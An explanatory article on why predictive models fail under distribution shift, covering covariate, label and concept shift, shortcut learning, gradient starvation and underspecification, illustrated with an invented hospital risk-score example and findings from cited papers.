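# Why predictive models fail in unfamiliar conditions, and how human judgement differs

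## What does it mean for a model to be confined to its training context?

A predictive model is a rule that uses known facts about a case to estimate something unknown about it. Banks use these models to judge whether a borrower will repay, weather services to forecast rain, and hospitals to identify patients in danger. In machine learning, a computer searches a large family of candidate rules for one whose estimates agree well with past cases, and people then apply that rule to new cases. This works as long as the new cases arise in much the same way as the old ones did. When conditions change, a model with an excellent record can start to fail badly, and often its output shows no sign of the failure. Researchers in medicine, computer science and psychology have studied why this happens, how much accuracy models lose, and whether people do any better under the same conditions.

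Suppose a hospital wants to predict which newly admitted patients will deteriorate within two days. For each past patient, its records contain an input X, whether a blood test result was high or normal, and an outcome Y, whether the patient deteriorated. (Real risk scores combine many inputs, but the argument is the same with one.) Of every 1,000 past patients, 240 had a high result, and 160 of them deteriorated. The other 760 had a normal result, and 40 of them deteriorated. A model fitted to these records will put the risk at 67% after a high result and about 5% after a normal one. If it has to give a yes-or-no prediction, it will predict yes after a high result and no after a normal one. It will then be wrong about 120 patients in 1,000, with 80 false alarms and 40 missed cases.

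Those 120 errors in 1,000 are the model's average error. Fitting a model means choosing the rule with the lowest average error on the records. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, explains that this average is a substitute for the average error over the whole population the records came from, which nobody can compute. The training distribution is how often each combination of input and outcome occurs in that population. In a held-out test, the hospital checks whether the rule has merely memorised its examples. It sets some records aside at random, fits the model to the rest, and measures the error on those set aside. This is a fair test of how the model performs on new patients from the same wards, in the same years, with the same laboratory. An external validation, which uses patients from another hospital or a later year, is a harder test.

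### What the records cannot settle

Much that affects the outcome hardly varied while the hospital gathered its data. One laboratory ran every test, the doctors followed one treatment protocol, and no epidemic was under way. Write C for all such background conditions and c₀ for the state they were in. Training then estimates

P(Y | X, C = c₀),

the probability of the outcome given the input *and those conditions*. The conditions c₀ are the training context. If they change to c₁, the hospital needs P(Y | X, C = c₁), which is a different quantity, and the records alone contain no information about it.

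Suppose two worlds are identical under c₀, but under c₁ a high result means a 67% risk in one and a 10% risk in the other. Both worlds generate the hospital's records with exactly the same probability, so no analysis of them can show which world we are in. A million more records collected under c₀ would sharpen the estimate for c₀ but would not help with c₁. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a world in which every "cat" becomes a "dog" overnight while the pictures stay the same, so nobody could detect the change from the pictures. *Causal Cellular Context Transfer Learning (C3TL)* (2026), a paper on predicting how unfamiliar kinds of cell respond to drugs and genetic changes, also starts from the point that, without further assumptions, the effect in a new context could be anything. In *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, Widmer and Kubat recount a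 theoretical result that even a learner given the correct answer after every prediction cannot keep up with a rule that may change without restriction.

Any prediction under c₁ therefore rests on an assumption from elsewhere. Usually this is the tacit assumption that the change in C makes no difference, which is often true. For example, repainting the wards will not make the risk score less accurate. The assumption can also be explicit. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2015) devised diagrams in which a researcher marks how two populations differ and how they are alike. A formal procedure then uses the diagram to determine whether a causal finding from the first population can carry over to the second. Researchers can run the procedure before collecting any data, but someone has to know enough about the populations to draw the diagram.

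In *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features*, Turney calls an input contextual if it helps predict the outcome only in combination with other inputs, as a speaker's accent does for a program that recognises vowels. In Turney's worked table, knowing only the contextual input leaves the chance of the outcome at 50%. But when the main input equals 1, the chance is 30% if the contextual input is 0 and 53% if it is 1. For those cases, a model trained only on data where the contextual input is 0 would predict that the outcome won't occur, and it would be wrong 53% of the time once the contextual input became 1. A model trained on data from both conditions, but with no record of the contextual input, would estimate a 44% chance, which is incorrect for either condition.

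A model fitted to data pooled from different environments can get the direction of a relation wrong. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulated several environments that differed in the average level of a hidden variable. The outcome rose with the input within each environment, but a straight line fitted to the pooled data sloped downwards.

Including a condition as an input helps only if it varied separately from the other inputs in the training data. *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (Yao, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in climate emulators, which are fast learned substitutes for physical simulations. In the historical record, carbon dioxide rises as the sea surface warms, so an emulator can use one as a proxy for the other and still reproduce past warming. When it is used to predict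 what would happen if carbon dioxide stayed fixed while the seas warmed as they did, it can give unrealistic predictions, even though each input stays within its familiar range and only the combination is new. Ordinary validation misses the fault because the two also move together in the test data. Yao and colleagues propose a remedy that relies on an assumption from known physics about how carbon dioxide first acts on the atmosphere.

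### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

A distribution shift is any difference between training and use in the joint distribution of inputs (X) and outcomes (Y). Cases from the new distribution are called out-of-distribution, or OOD. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that researchers had been using several names for the same concept, and sometimes the same name for different concepts. Most authors now define the types of shift by factoring the joint distribution as either P(X)P(Y | X) or P(Y)P(X | Y).

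In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. Amos Storkey's chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a smoking ban, which changes how many people smoke but not the cancer risk of a person whose own habits stay the same. Similarly, if the hospital becomes a referral centre and 600 patients in 1,000 now have a high result, but the risk after each result is unchanged, the best prediction for any given patient stays the same. Although no other rule based on this test would do better, the hospital's error rate nearly doubles, to 221 in 1,000, because more of its patients are now in the high-result group, whose outcomes are harder to predict.

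That reassurance has limits. A model too simple for the true relation, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, fits best where the training cases were densest and may fit poorly where the new ones are. If the new patients have test values that never occurred in training, the best predictor is unchanged, but the model never learned the part that covers those values. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also present an example in which the best dividing line between two classes moves, but it doesn't meet their own definition of covariate shift. It moves one class's cluster of cases and leaves the other in place, which changes P(Y | X).

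Label shift is the reverse case, in which P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) notes that this suits problems where the outcome produces the input, as diseases produce symptoms. In the hospital's records, 80% of the patients who deteriorated had a high test result, against 10% of those who did not. Suppose those two figures stay the same because an illness already under way raises the test result, while the share of patients who deteriorate falls from 20% to 5% in a quiet season. Of 1,000 patients, 40 who will deteriorate and 95 who will not now have a high result, so the risk after a high result drops from 67% to 30%. The best predictor has therefore changed, and it now predicts that no patient will deteriorate, even after a high result.

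Under concept shift, P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays the same. Suppose the hospital begins to treat every patient with a high result immediately. The number of patients with high results stays at 240, but only 60 of them now deteriorate, so the correct risk estimate for them falls from 67% to 25%. The term also covers a change in what the outcome means. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of news articles, which count as local or world news depending on where the newspaper is.

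The invented figures for the hospital, side by side, count errors per 1,000 patients:

| Situation | Patients with a high result | Risk after a high result | Risk after a normal result | Errors of the original rule | Errors of the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 240 | 67% | 5% | 120 | 120 |
| Covariate shift | 600 | 67% | 5% | 221 | 221 |
| Label shift | 135 | 30% | 1% | 105 | 50 |
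| Concept shift | 240 | 25% | 5% | 220 | 100 |

Only covariate shift leaves the best predictor unchanged. The error rate doesn't reliably show which shift has occurred. It is almost the same when covariate shift leaves the model needing no correction as when concept shift makes it badly out of date. Under label shift, the error rate is lower than in training, even though the model makes twice as many mistakes as necessary.

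Lipton and colleagues showed that label shift can be corrected without any new outcomes. In the quiet season, 13.5% of the hospital's test results are high. If p is the unknown share of patients who will deteriorate, then 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.135, so p = 0.05, and Bayes' rule then gives the 30% risk after a high result. But this correction works only for label shift. If high results had fallen to 13.5% because the hospital was admitting milder cases, with the risk after each result unchanged, that would be covariate shift and the correct figure would still be 67%. The test results are the same in both cases, so someone has to know why high results became less common to choose the right figure.

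### Context shift

Real changes seldom keep one factor fixed. Reddy and colleagues note that when a hidden variable influences both inputs and outcome, a change in that variable can cause all of these shifts at once. Which shifts are most common also depends on the kind of data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) contrasts images with tables of records. In images, mainly the inputs shift, because people label the same object the same way in any picture. In tables, missing variables make changes in P(Y | X) common. A hospital score uses tabular data, so it is prone to these changes in P(Y | X).

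Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, objects to starting from a comparison of two samples. On this view, a distribution shift between samples results from a change in how people created, collected or curated the data. Groh calls this change a context shift, defined as a change in the process behind the data that a person would recognise as meaningful. It may involve who was included in the sample, the passage of time, or tampering with the inputs. The way to look for it is to ask questions such as whom the task serves, where and when it takes place, how people take the measurements, and whether anyone is intervening in the meantime.

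Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else besides the disease. With data from real patients, a statistician could have diagnosed an extreme covariate shift, but anyone who knew where the healthy samples came from could have predicted before such data existed that the classifier would fail.

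Such changes are routine in medicine. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time, so one favourable external validation cannot validate a model permanently. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* found that differences in how clinics measure a model's inputs can alone substantially affect its performance. Using a model can also change its context. *Dive into Deep Learning* observes that if a bank lends to applicants who wear Oxford shoes because past borrowers who wore them repaid, all applicants will soon wear them without becoming any more likely to repay.

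Nobody can compute context shift. Groh concedes that dealing with it fully would require knowledge of the entire population and how it varies over time and place, whereas measuring a distribution shift takes only two datasets. The concept is better understood as a guide to where to look for problems.

### Brittleness, overfitting and attack

Before researchers applied the word "brittle" to machine learning, they used it for rule-based expert systems, which are programs that reason from hand-written if-then rules. Those systems worked on the cases their authors had foreseen but could fail abruptly on cases that were only slightly different.

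A fitted model is brittle if its accuracy drops sharply when conditions change but the task stays the same. For example, a hospital's score for predicting which patients will deteriorate might stop working when the laboratory gets a new machine. Models become brittle partly because they rely on shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the outcome in the training context but not reliably outside it.

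Overfitting differs from brittleness. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its sample, so it does worse on new cases even when conditions haven't changed. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that a model's performance can look excellent in the data used to develop it and be much lower in a separate set from the same population. A held-out test reveals overfitting but not brittleness, because the held-out cases share the training context. Models that score equally on such a test may behave quite differently in other contexts, a problem called underspecification.

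Overfitting and a change in the data are easy to confuse in practice. Groh recounts how researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labelled pictures, by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by between 3% and 15% across 67 ImageNet models and 34 CIFAR-10 models. The more likely cause was some subtle difference in the new pictures, since neither sampling error nor years of tuning to the old ones appeared to explain the drop.

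Adversarial inputs are inputs that someone has altered on purpose to make a model err, for instance by putting a small sticker on a stop sign. Groh counts them as a form of context shift, but they work differently enough to treat separately. An attacker looks for the change that does the most damage, whereas a new laboratory machine or treatment protocol is not aimed at the model. In its advice to policymakers, CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, also separates settings where people have a motive to subvert a model from settings where a familiar relationship suddenly breaks, as many did in the COVID-19 pandemic. Spam falls between the two. Its senders try to beat the filter, but the filter's owner sees messages that slowly stop resembling those it was trained on.

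## Why does training favour patterns that later stop holding?

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from moons (*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). A neural network is a model made of layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, known as weights. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed the same rule. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned positions instead of shapes. The researchers call it shortcut learning when a model passes a held-out test by relying on a pattern like this and then fails under other conditions.

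Three rules would have got every training picture right: going by shape, going by position, or counting white pixels (the moons were smaller than the stars). Nothing in the pictures favours any one of them. People would go by shape because they know what stars and moons are. The rule the network learned depended on its design. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, could not have gone by position.

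In most real problems, one candidate feature predicts better than the others in the training context, and that can be enough to determine which one a model uses.

### When the shortcut predicts better

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, analyses this in a model with only two inputs. In a hospital, these might be a blood test and the position of the patient's bed. Suppose half the patients deteriorate, and nurses put the patients they are worried about near their desk, so a bed there also predicts deterioration. The blood test is the stable feature, since it reflects the illness itself and is equally reliable in every hospital. Bed position is the shortcut, because each hospital assigns beds in its own way.

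Li measures an input's strength as the share of cases where it agrees with the outcome minus the share where it disagrees. This strength is γ (gamma) for the stable feature and ρ (rho) for the shortcut. Since the two shares add up to 1, a rule that follows the stable feature is wrong in (1 − γ)/2 of cases, and one that follows the shortcut is wrong in (1 − ρ)/2. γ is the same in every setting, but ρ varies.

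Li sets γ at 0.55 and ρ at 0.80 in training, then tests the model in one setting where ρ is 0.70 and another where it is −0.30. A negative ρ means that the shortcut is wrong more often than right, as it would be in a hospital that keeps the beds near the desk for patients who are about to go home. The formulas give these error rates, with two more values of ρ added for comparison:

| Setting | ρ | Errors when following the shortcut | Errors when following the stable feature |
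|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.80 | 10% | 22.5% |
| Slightly weaker shortcut | 0.70 | 15% | 22.5% |
| Break-even point | 0.55 | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Uninformative shortcut | 0 | 50% | 22.5% |
| Reversed shortcut | −0.30 | 65% | 22.5% |

Li proves that logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, learns to follow the shortcut whenever ρ_train > γ, assuming the common penalty on large weights. This happens because following the shortcut produces fewer errors on the training data. If the bed and the blood test err independently, as Li assumes, they conflict for 280 of every 1,000 training patients. The bed is right about roughly 202 of these patients and the blood test about 78, so a model that followed the blood test would make about 125 more errors per 1,000 than one that followed the bed.

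Collecting more records from the same hospital only makes training more certain to pick the shortcut. If training picks whichever of the two rules made fewer errors on the records, then by Li's bound it has at least a 54% chance of picking the shortcut with 100 records, and more than a 99% chance with 600. Pooling records from several hospitals may not help either, because ρ_train is an average. A shortcut with a strength of 0.95 in one hospital and 0.65 in another of the same size has the same effect on training as one with a strength of 0.80 in both. The gap between the two hospitals is evidence that the shortcut is unstable, but training on the pooled records doesn't use it.

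The shortcut therefore remains a better rule than the blood test until ρ drops below 0.55. In the hospital where ρ is 0.70, the error rate has risen from 10% to 15%, but switching to the blood test would raise it to 22.5%. The model does worse than a coin toss only when ρ drops below zero. Predicting whether a model will fail requires knowing both that it relies on a shortcut and how that shortcut behaves in the new setting.

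*Gradient Starvation* (2020), a paper on why networks neglect useful features, reports an experiment close to Li's model. The task was to classify handwritten digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a rule based on shape could be right at most 75% of the time. The researchers also coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label in 90% of one training set and 80% of another, but in only 10% of the test set. In Li's terms, γ is 0.50, ρ_train is about 0.70 and ρ in the test is −0.80. An ordinary network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test, while a network trained on grey digits scored 73.0% in the test. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, the ordinary network scored 9.4%, about what a rule based purely on colour would score.

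### When the stable feature would have been enough

The model in that experiment relied on colour because shape was the weaker predictor. But models also rely on shortcuts when the stable feature predicts the label perfectly. One common task using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is to classify each person's hair as blond or dark. Hair colour alone determines the right answer, but most of the blond people are women, and blond men make up only 1,387 of about 162,000 training pictures. *Gradient Starvation* reports that an ordinary network correctly classified 94.6% of all test pictures but only 40.4% of those of blond men.

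Li's two-input model cannot reproduce this failure. When γ is 1, logistic regression still gives the shortcut some weight, but always less than it gives the stable feature, so the model makes no errors in any setting.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reproduces shortcut learning by adding irrelevant inputs and making the shortcut numerically larger than the stable feature. The outcome is +1 or −1, and the stable feature always equals it. The shortcut is +10 or −10, and its sign matches the outcome in 90% of training cases but only 10% of test cases. The other 298 inputs are random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 cases got all of them right, but fewer than 40% of the test cases. A model using only the stable feature would have got every case right in both sets.

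Their explanation concerns margins. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin of a case is this total multiplied by the correct answer, so a large positive margin means a confident and correct prediction. Training usually minimises a measure of error called cross-entropy, which in this setting is log(1 + e^(−margin)) for each case. This gets smaller as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins even after every prediction is correct. Earlier work had proved that when a linear rule can separate the two classes, the model in the long run classifies in the same way as the max-margin classifier. The max-margin classifier is the rule with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, among all those that give every training case a margin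 of at least 1.

Keeping the weights small favours inputs with large values. In an invented example with ten training cases, the stable feature always equals the outcome, which is +1 or −1. The shortcut is ten times the outcome in nine cases, but in the tenth the outcome is +1 and the shortcut is −10. The tenth case also has an irrelevant smudge, an input that is 5 there and 0 in the other cases. A rule that uses only the stable feature needs a weight of 1 to give every case a margin of 1, so its sum of squared weights is 1. A rule that uses the shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1 to give the nine ordinary cases a margin of 1, but this leaves the tenth with a margin of −1. A weight of 0.4 on the smudge raises that margin to 1. The sum of squared weights for this rule is 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17.

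The max-margin classifier does slightly better than this by mixing all three inputs, with a sum of about 0.15. In the nine ordinary cases, the shortcut contributes 0.85 of the margin and the stable feature only 0.15. The classifier will get a new case wrong if the shortcut doesn't match the outcome and there is no smudge.

In the experiment by Puli and colleagues, the noise inputs play the same role as the smudge. Each exceptional case has its own combination of 298 random numbers, so the model can memorise the exceptions without much effect on the other cases. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if there are few enough exceptions, enough noise inputs and a large enough shortcut. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than there are training cases, although many researchers had blamed shortcut learning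 partly on models having too many weights.

If this explanation is right, a training method that doesn't reward ever larger margins should avoid the problem. Puli and colleagues tested this by changing the measure of error so that it is lowest when every case has the same moderate margin. On the artificial data, the linear model then got nearly all the test cases right. On CelebA, four versions of this method reached a worst-group accuracy of between 79% and 83%, compared with 73% for ordinary training with carefully chosen settings. This improvement was much smaller than the one on the artificial data.

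Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that margins are only part of the explanation. They prove that a shortcut can still dominate a linear network under a strong penalty on large margins. This is compatible with Puli and colleagues' result because the two rest on different assumptions about the data. Puli and colleagues' stable feature is always exactly +1 or −1, so a rule based on it alone can give every case the same margin. Lim and colleagues assume that cases vary around a few typical examples, as real pictures do. Under that assumption, no linear rule can make all the margins equal, and the patterns that most training cases share keep the most influence.

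### How the learning signal fades

The order in which a network learns its features also matters. In a very wide network trained to minimise squared error, the remaining error for each pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where t is training time, η (eta) is the learning rate and λ (lambda) measures how easily the network learns that pattern. In Lim and colleagues' analysis, λ is larger for patterns that many cases share and that have large input values. If λ is five times as large for the shortcut as for the stable feature, then when 1% of the shortcut's error remains, 40% of the stable feature's error remains. Lim and colleagues also measured how well labels predicted the truth and how easy they were to learn in two sets of photographs, CelebA and Waterbirds. (Waterbirds mostly shows waterbirds against water and land birds against land.) The labels that networks learned were less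 predictive than the correct labels but easier to learn.

With cross-entropy, learning one feature can also slow down the learning of another. Each training step changes the weights according to the gradient, which is the sum of the corrections from each case. The size of a case's correction is proportional to 1/(1 + e^margin), which is 0.5 when the margin is 0 but less than 0.007 when it is 5. Once the shortcut has given most cases a large margin, those cases have almost no further effect on the weights, so they do little to strengthen the stable feature even though they contain it too. The few cases where the shortcut fails still have an effect, but the network may memorise them instead of learning the stable feature.

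*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for this effect. *Gradient Starvation* illustrates it with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on this book could learn to play chess or to follow the arrows. Once it follows the arrows, its error on the book is close to zero, so little gradient is left for learning chess.

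The same paper demonstrates the effect with points on a plane. When the two classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, a network used both axes and learned a curved boundary between the classes. The researchers then shifted the points a little, so that a narrow gap separated the classes horizontally. The network then used only the horizontal axis, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Neither longer training nor several standard methods for preventing overfitting changed this.

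Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, separated the effect of fading gradients from that of margins. They made two copies of a set of pictures and added a mark to each picture. The mark agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other, so it didn't help predict the label. For a second training set, they repeated the pictures whose marks agreed until they outnumbered the rest by ten to one. Repeating a picture doesn't change the max-margin classifier, because that depends only on which pictures are present. Even so, networks trained on the second set relied more on the mark.

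They attribute this to the start of training, when every case has about the same influence and the shortcut gains weight in proportion to its strength in the training data. Later gradients can remove that weight, but they are tiny. In a simple linear version of the problem, the shortcut's weight relative to the stable feature's shrinks only as fast as 1/ln t, where t is the number of training steps. Halving the relative weight reached at 1,000 steps therefore takes until about step 1,000,000.

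Researchers disagree about how much gradient starvation explains. Puli and colleagues point out that their own data violate an assumption of the theory, but the remedy derived from it still works on those data, which they argue is because it evens out the margins. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on coloured digits and found that colour dominated early on but the digits themselves dominated later, so learning of the stable feature was delayed rather than prevented. Calculating each update from a smaller batch of pictures weakened the reliance on colour. Adding random noise to the pictures strengthened it, which fits Puli and colleagues' finding that noise helps a model memorise exceptions.

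Preferring easily learned patterns also helps if the dominant pattern still holds when people use the model, because ignoring weaker ones protects the network from overfitting. *Gradient Starvation* suggests that this may partly explain why very large networks do well on new cases from the same source as their training data.

### Some well-known shortcuts

The best-known example comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified it as an Indian elephant. They also tested many other pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 22% of ResNet-50's matched the shape, compared with 96% of people's.

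The training pictures were a large part of the reason networks relied on texture. On ImageNet, a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the correct label in its top five predictions for 70% of pictures. The researchers repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer revealed the object. When they trained and tested the same kind of network on the repainted pictures, its top-five accuracy was 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified by shape 81% of the time.

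Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticised the original test because its mixed pictures had texture all over the background as well as on the object, and the textures themselves contained pieces of shape. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they destroyed local shapes by cutting the pictures into small squares and shuffling them. With a modern training procedure, it kept 62% after the same shuffling. Older networks did rely too heavily on small details, but those details were local shapes rather than texture.

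Backgrounds can be shortcuts too. *Noise or Signal* (2020) found that models could identify objects from the background alone, and made mistakes when the background came from a picture of something else. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) used photographs of wild animals from twenty fixed automatic cameras. Models trained on some of the locations were poor at recognising animals at the others. Geirhos and colleagues also mention a network that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

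Animals and students learn shortcuts as well. Geirhos and colleagues retell a colleague's story about rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in the walls' colour, although rats have poor colour vision, and they lost this apparent ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. A student who memorises a history book may do better in a multiple-choice exam than one who tries to understand the period, but then do badly on an essay. Gradient starvation also has a parallel in animals, which psychologists call blocking. An animal that has learned that a flash of light means food sometimes fails to learn that a second, equally reliable signal means food too. Shortcut learning can therefore occur whenever a learner can succeed at a test without the ability that the test is supposed to measure.

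### Failures forced by the data and failures due to the learner

In the hospital example, the blood test is right only 77.5% of the time, so the most accurate rule in the training context predicts from the bed. Even an ideal learner with unlimited records would adopt this shortcut. Avoiding it means accepting more errors now in return for fewer if conditions change, and the hospital cannot tell from its records whether that is worthwhile. The coloured digits are similar, since shape was right at most 75% of the time in training and colour about 85%.

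In CelebA, the failure comes from the way the network learns. A rule based on hair colour would make no errors in training or afterwards, but the network fails to find it, partly because training favours large margins and the gradient fades. A different training method can therefore help even when future conditions are unknown. Geirhos and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training that only learns differences between classes, unlike generative methods, which model what the members of each class look like.

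Nagarajan and colleagues drew this distinction because most earlier explanations had assumed either that the stable feature was only partly informative or that it was harder to learn than the shortcut. To tell which kind of failure has occurred, researchers can train a model on the stable feature alone and check whether it does as well in the training context as a model trained on all the inputs, but only if they already know which feature is stable. In tasks such as naming the object in a picture, the input usually contains enough information to determine the answer, so failures are often due to the learner. The inputs for forecasting illness or loan repayment rarely contain enough information, so a model usually becomes less accurate in its training context if it gives up a predictive shortcut.

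## Why do tests and the model's own confidence miss the weakness?

Before a hospital uses a risk score, it will want to know whether the score relies on a shortcut, such as the position of the bed. The usual check is to test the score on records held out from training. But these records come from the same setting as the training data, so the bed's position predicts well in them too, and the test can miss the shortcut.

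Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, note that for any distribution other than the training one, classical theory gives only a bound on how much accuracy can change:

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′).

Here acc_D(f) is the accuracy of model f on the training distribution D, acc_D′(f) is its accuracy on the new distribution D′, and d measures how far apart the two distributions are. One such measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. In the invented hospital figures, this distance is 15 percentage points for the label shift, but the original rule's accuracy changes by only 1.5 points. For the concept shift, the distance is 10 points and accuracy falls by the full 10. The bound therefore gives the most that accuracy could fall, which may be much more than it actually falls.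 Calculating the bound also requires outcomes from the new setting, and a hospital that had those could measure the model's accuracy directly.

### Many models with the same test result

A held-out test also cannot choose between models that do equally well on it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define the problem in terms of a pipeline, meaning the whole procedure that turns training data into a finished model. Let F be the set of rules the pipeline could produce, and let R(f) be the average error of rule f on the training distribution. The near-best rules form the set

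F* = {f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε},

where R_min is the lowest error any rule in F achieves and ε is a difference too small to matter. The pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. This does no harm if they all behave alike in use. If they don't, the choice between them matters, but the pipeline makes it arbitrarily. It can depend on the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and other random choices in training.

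D'Amour and colleagues show the problem first in a simple model of an epidemic, which divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered. The number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D,

where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how long an infected person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D separately.

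Suppose infections grow by 10% a day in a city of a million people. A disease with D = 2 days and β = 0.6 fits that growth as well as one with D = 20 days and β = 0.15, but about 15,000 people are infected at the peak in the first case and about 300,000 in the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from this model, so its form was exactly right, but they still found fits to the same early data whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude. The starting value of D in the computer's search determined the forecast. Epidemiologists avoid this by using other evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus.

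D'Amour and colleagues distinguish failures caused by underspecification from those that the data force on a model. Their example of the second kind is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions, which carried information missing from the rest of the picture. All models from the same pipeline should share a failure of that kind, whereas only some will have a failure that comes from underspecification.

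Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, call the difference between the information a dataset contains and the information the task requires an underspecification gap. The pictures of stars and moons had such a gap. A general preference for shape would not close every such gap, because colour is a sensible guide to traffic signs. Teney and colleagues trained several models on the same questions about photographs while penalising them for relying on the same features. Three of the models gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data but based them on different parts of the photographs. They conclude that accuracy on familiar data cannot identify the model that will do best elsewhere without an added assumption.

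### Stress tests on models that differ only in their random seed

A stress test checks for a specific behaviour that the held-out test leaves open. D'Amour and colleagues use three types:

- A stratified test divides ordinary test cases into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and compares accuracy between them.
- A shifted test measures average accuracy on data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as pictures from a new camera.
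- A contrastive test changes one thing about a case and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. For example, a hospital could move a patient's bed in the record and see whether the predicted risk moves too.

To detect underspecification, researchers trained each model several times, usually changing only the random seed. They confirmed that the copies did about equally well on the held-out test, then gave them all the same stress test.

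One experiment used a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The researchers trained ten copies on pictures from the United States and India, with different random starting weights for the final stage of training. They then tested the copies on 287 pictures from a type of camera not used in training. The copies' scores varied more on these than on the 3,712 pictures in the standard test, and the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). For two of the copies, the researchers also compared the predicted risks with how often patients had the disease. The relationship was nearly identical in both copies for each of the four familiar cameras, but clearly different for the new one. A hospital that bought one of these two copies could not have told from the standard test which one it had.

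Ten copies of a model for diagnosing skin conditions gave weaker evidence. The copies differed more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall. Chance could explain most of this, but probably not the variation for one skin type with 798 cases (p = 0.03).

A second task was to predict sudden kidney damage up to 48 hours ahead from the hospital records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose it from a blood test that most patients have in the morning as part of a routine panel. Patients who need closer monitoring often have extra tests at other times, so the timing of a test reflects the doctors' concern as well as the patient's kidneys. The researchers trained 15 models, using three network designs and five seeds for each. All 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a standard measure of accuracy in the held-out test.

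The researchers then shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. The scores fell and spread further apart. Two models that differed only in their random seed reacted very differently, and most of the decisions that changed in one model were for different patients or times than those that changed in the other. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without time stamps did just as well on the held-out test, so the hospital could have removed the time-of-day shortcut without losing accuracy under the training conditions.

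Fifty copies of ResNet-50 averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not predict its score on the pixelated ones. In a language task, 100 models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. They all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women and men do.

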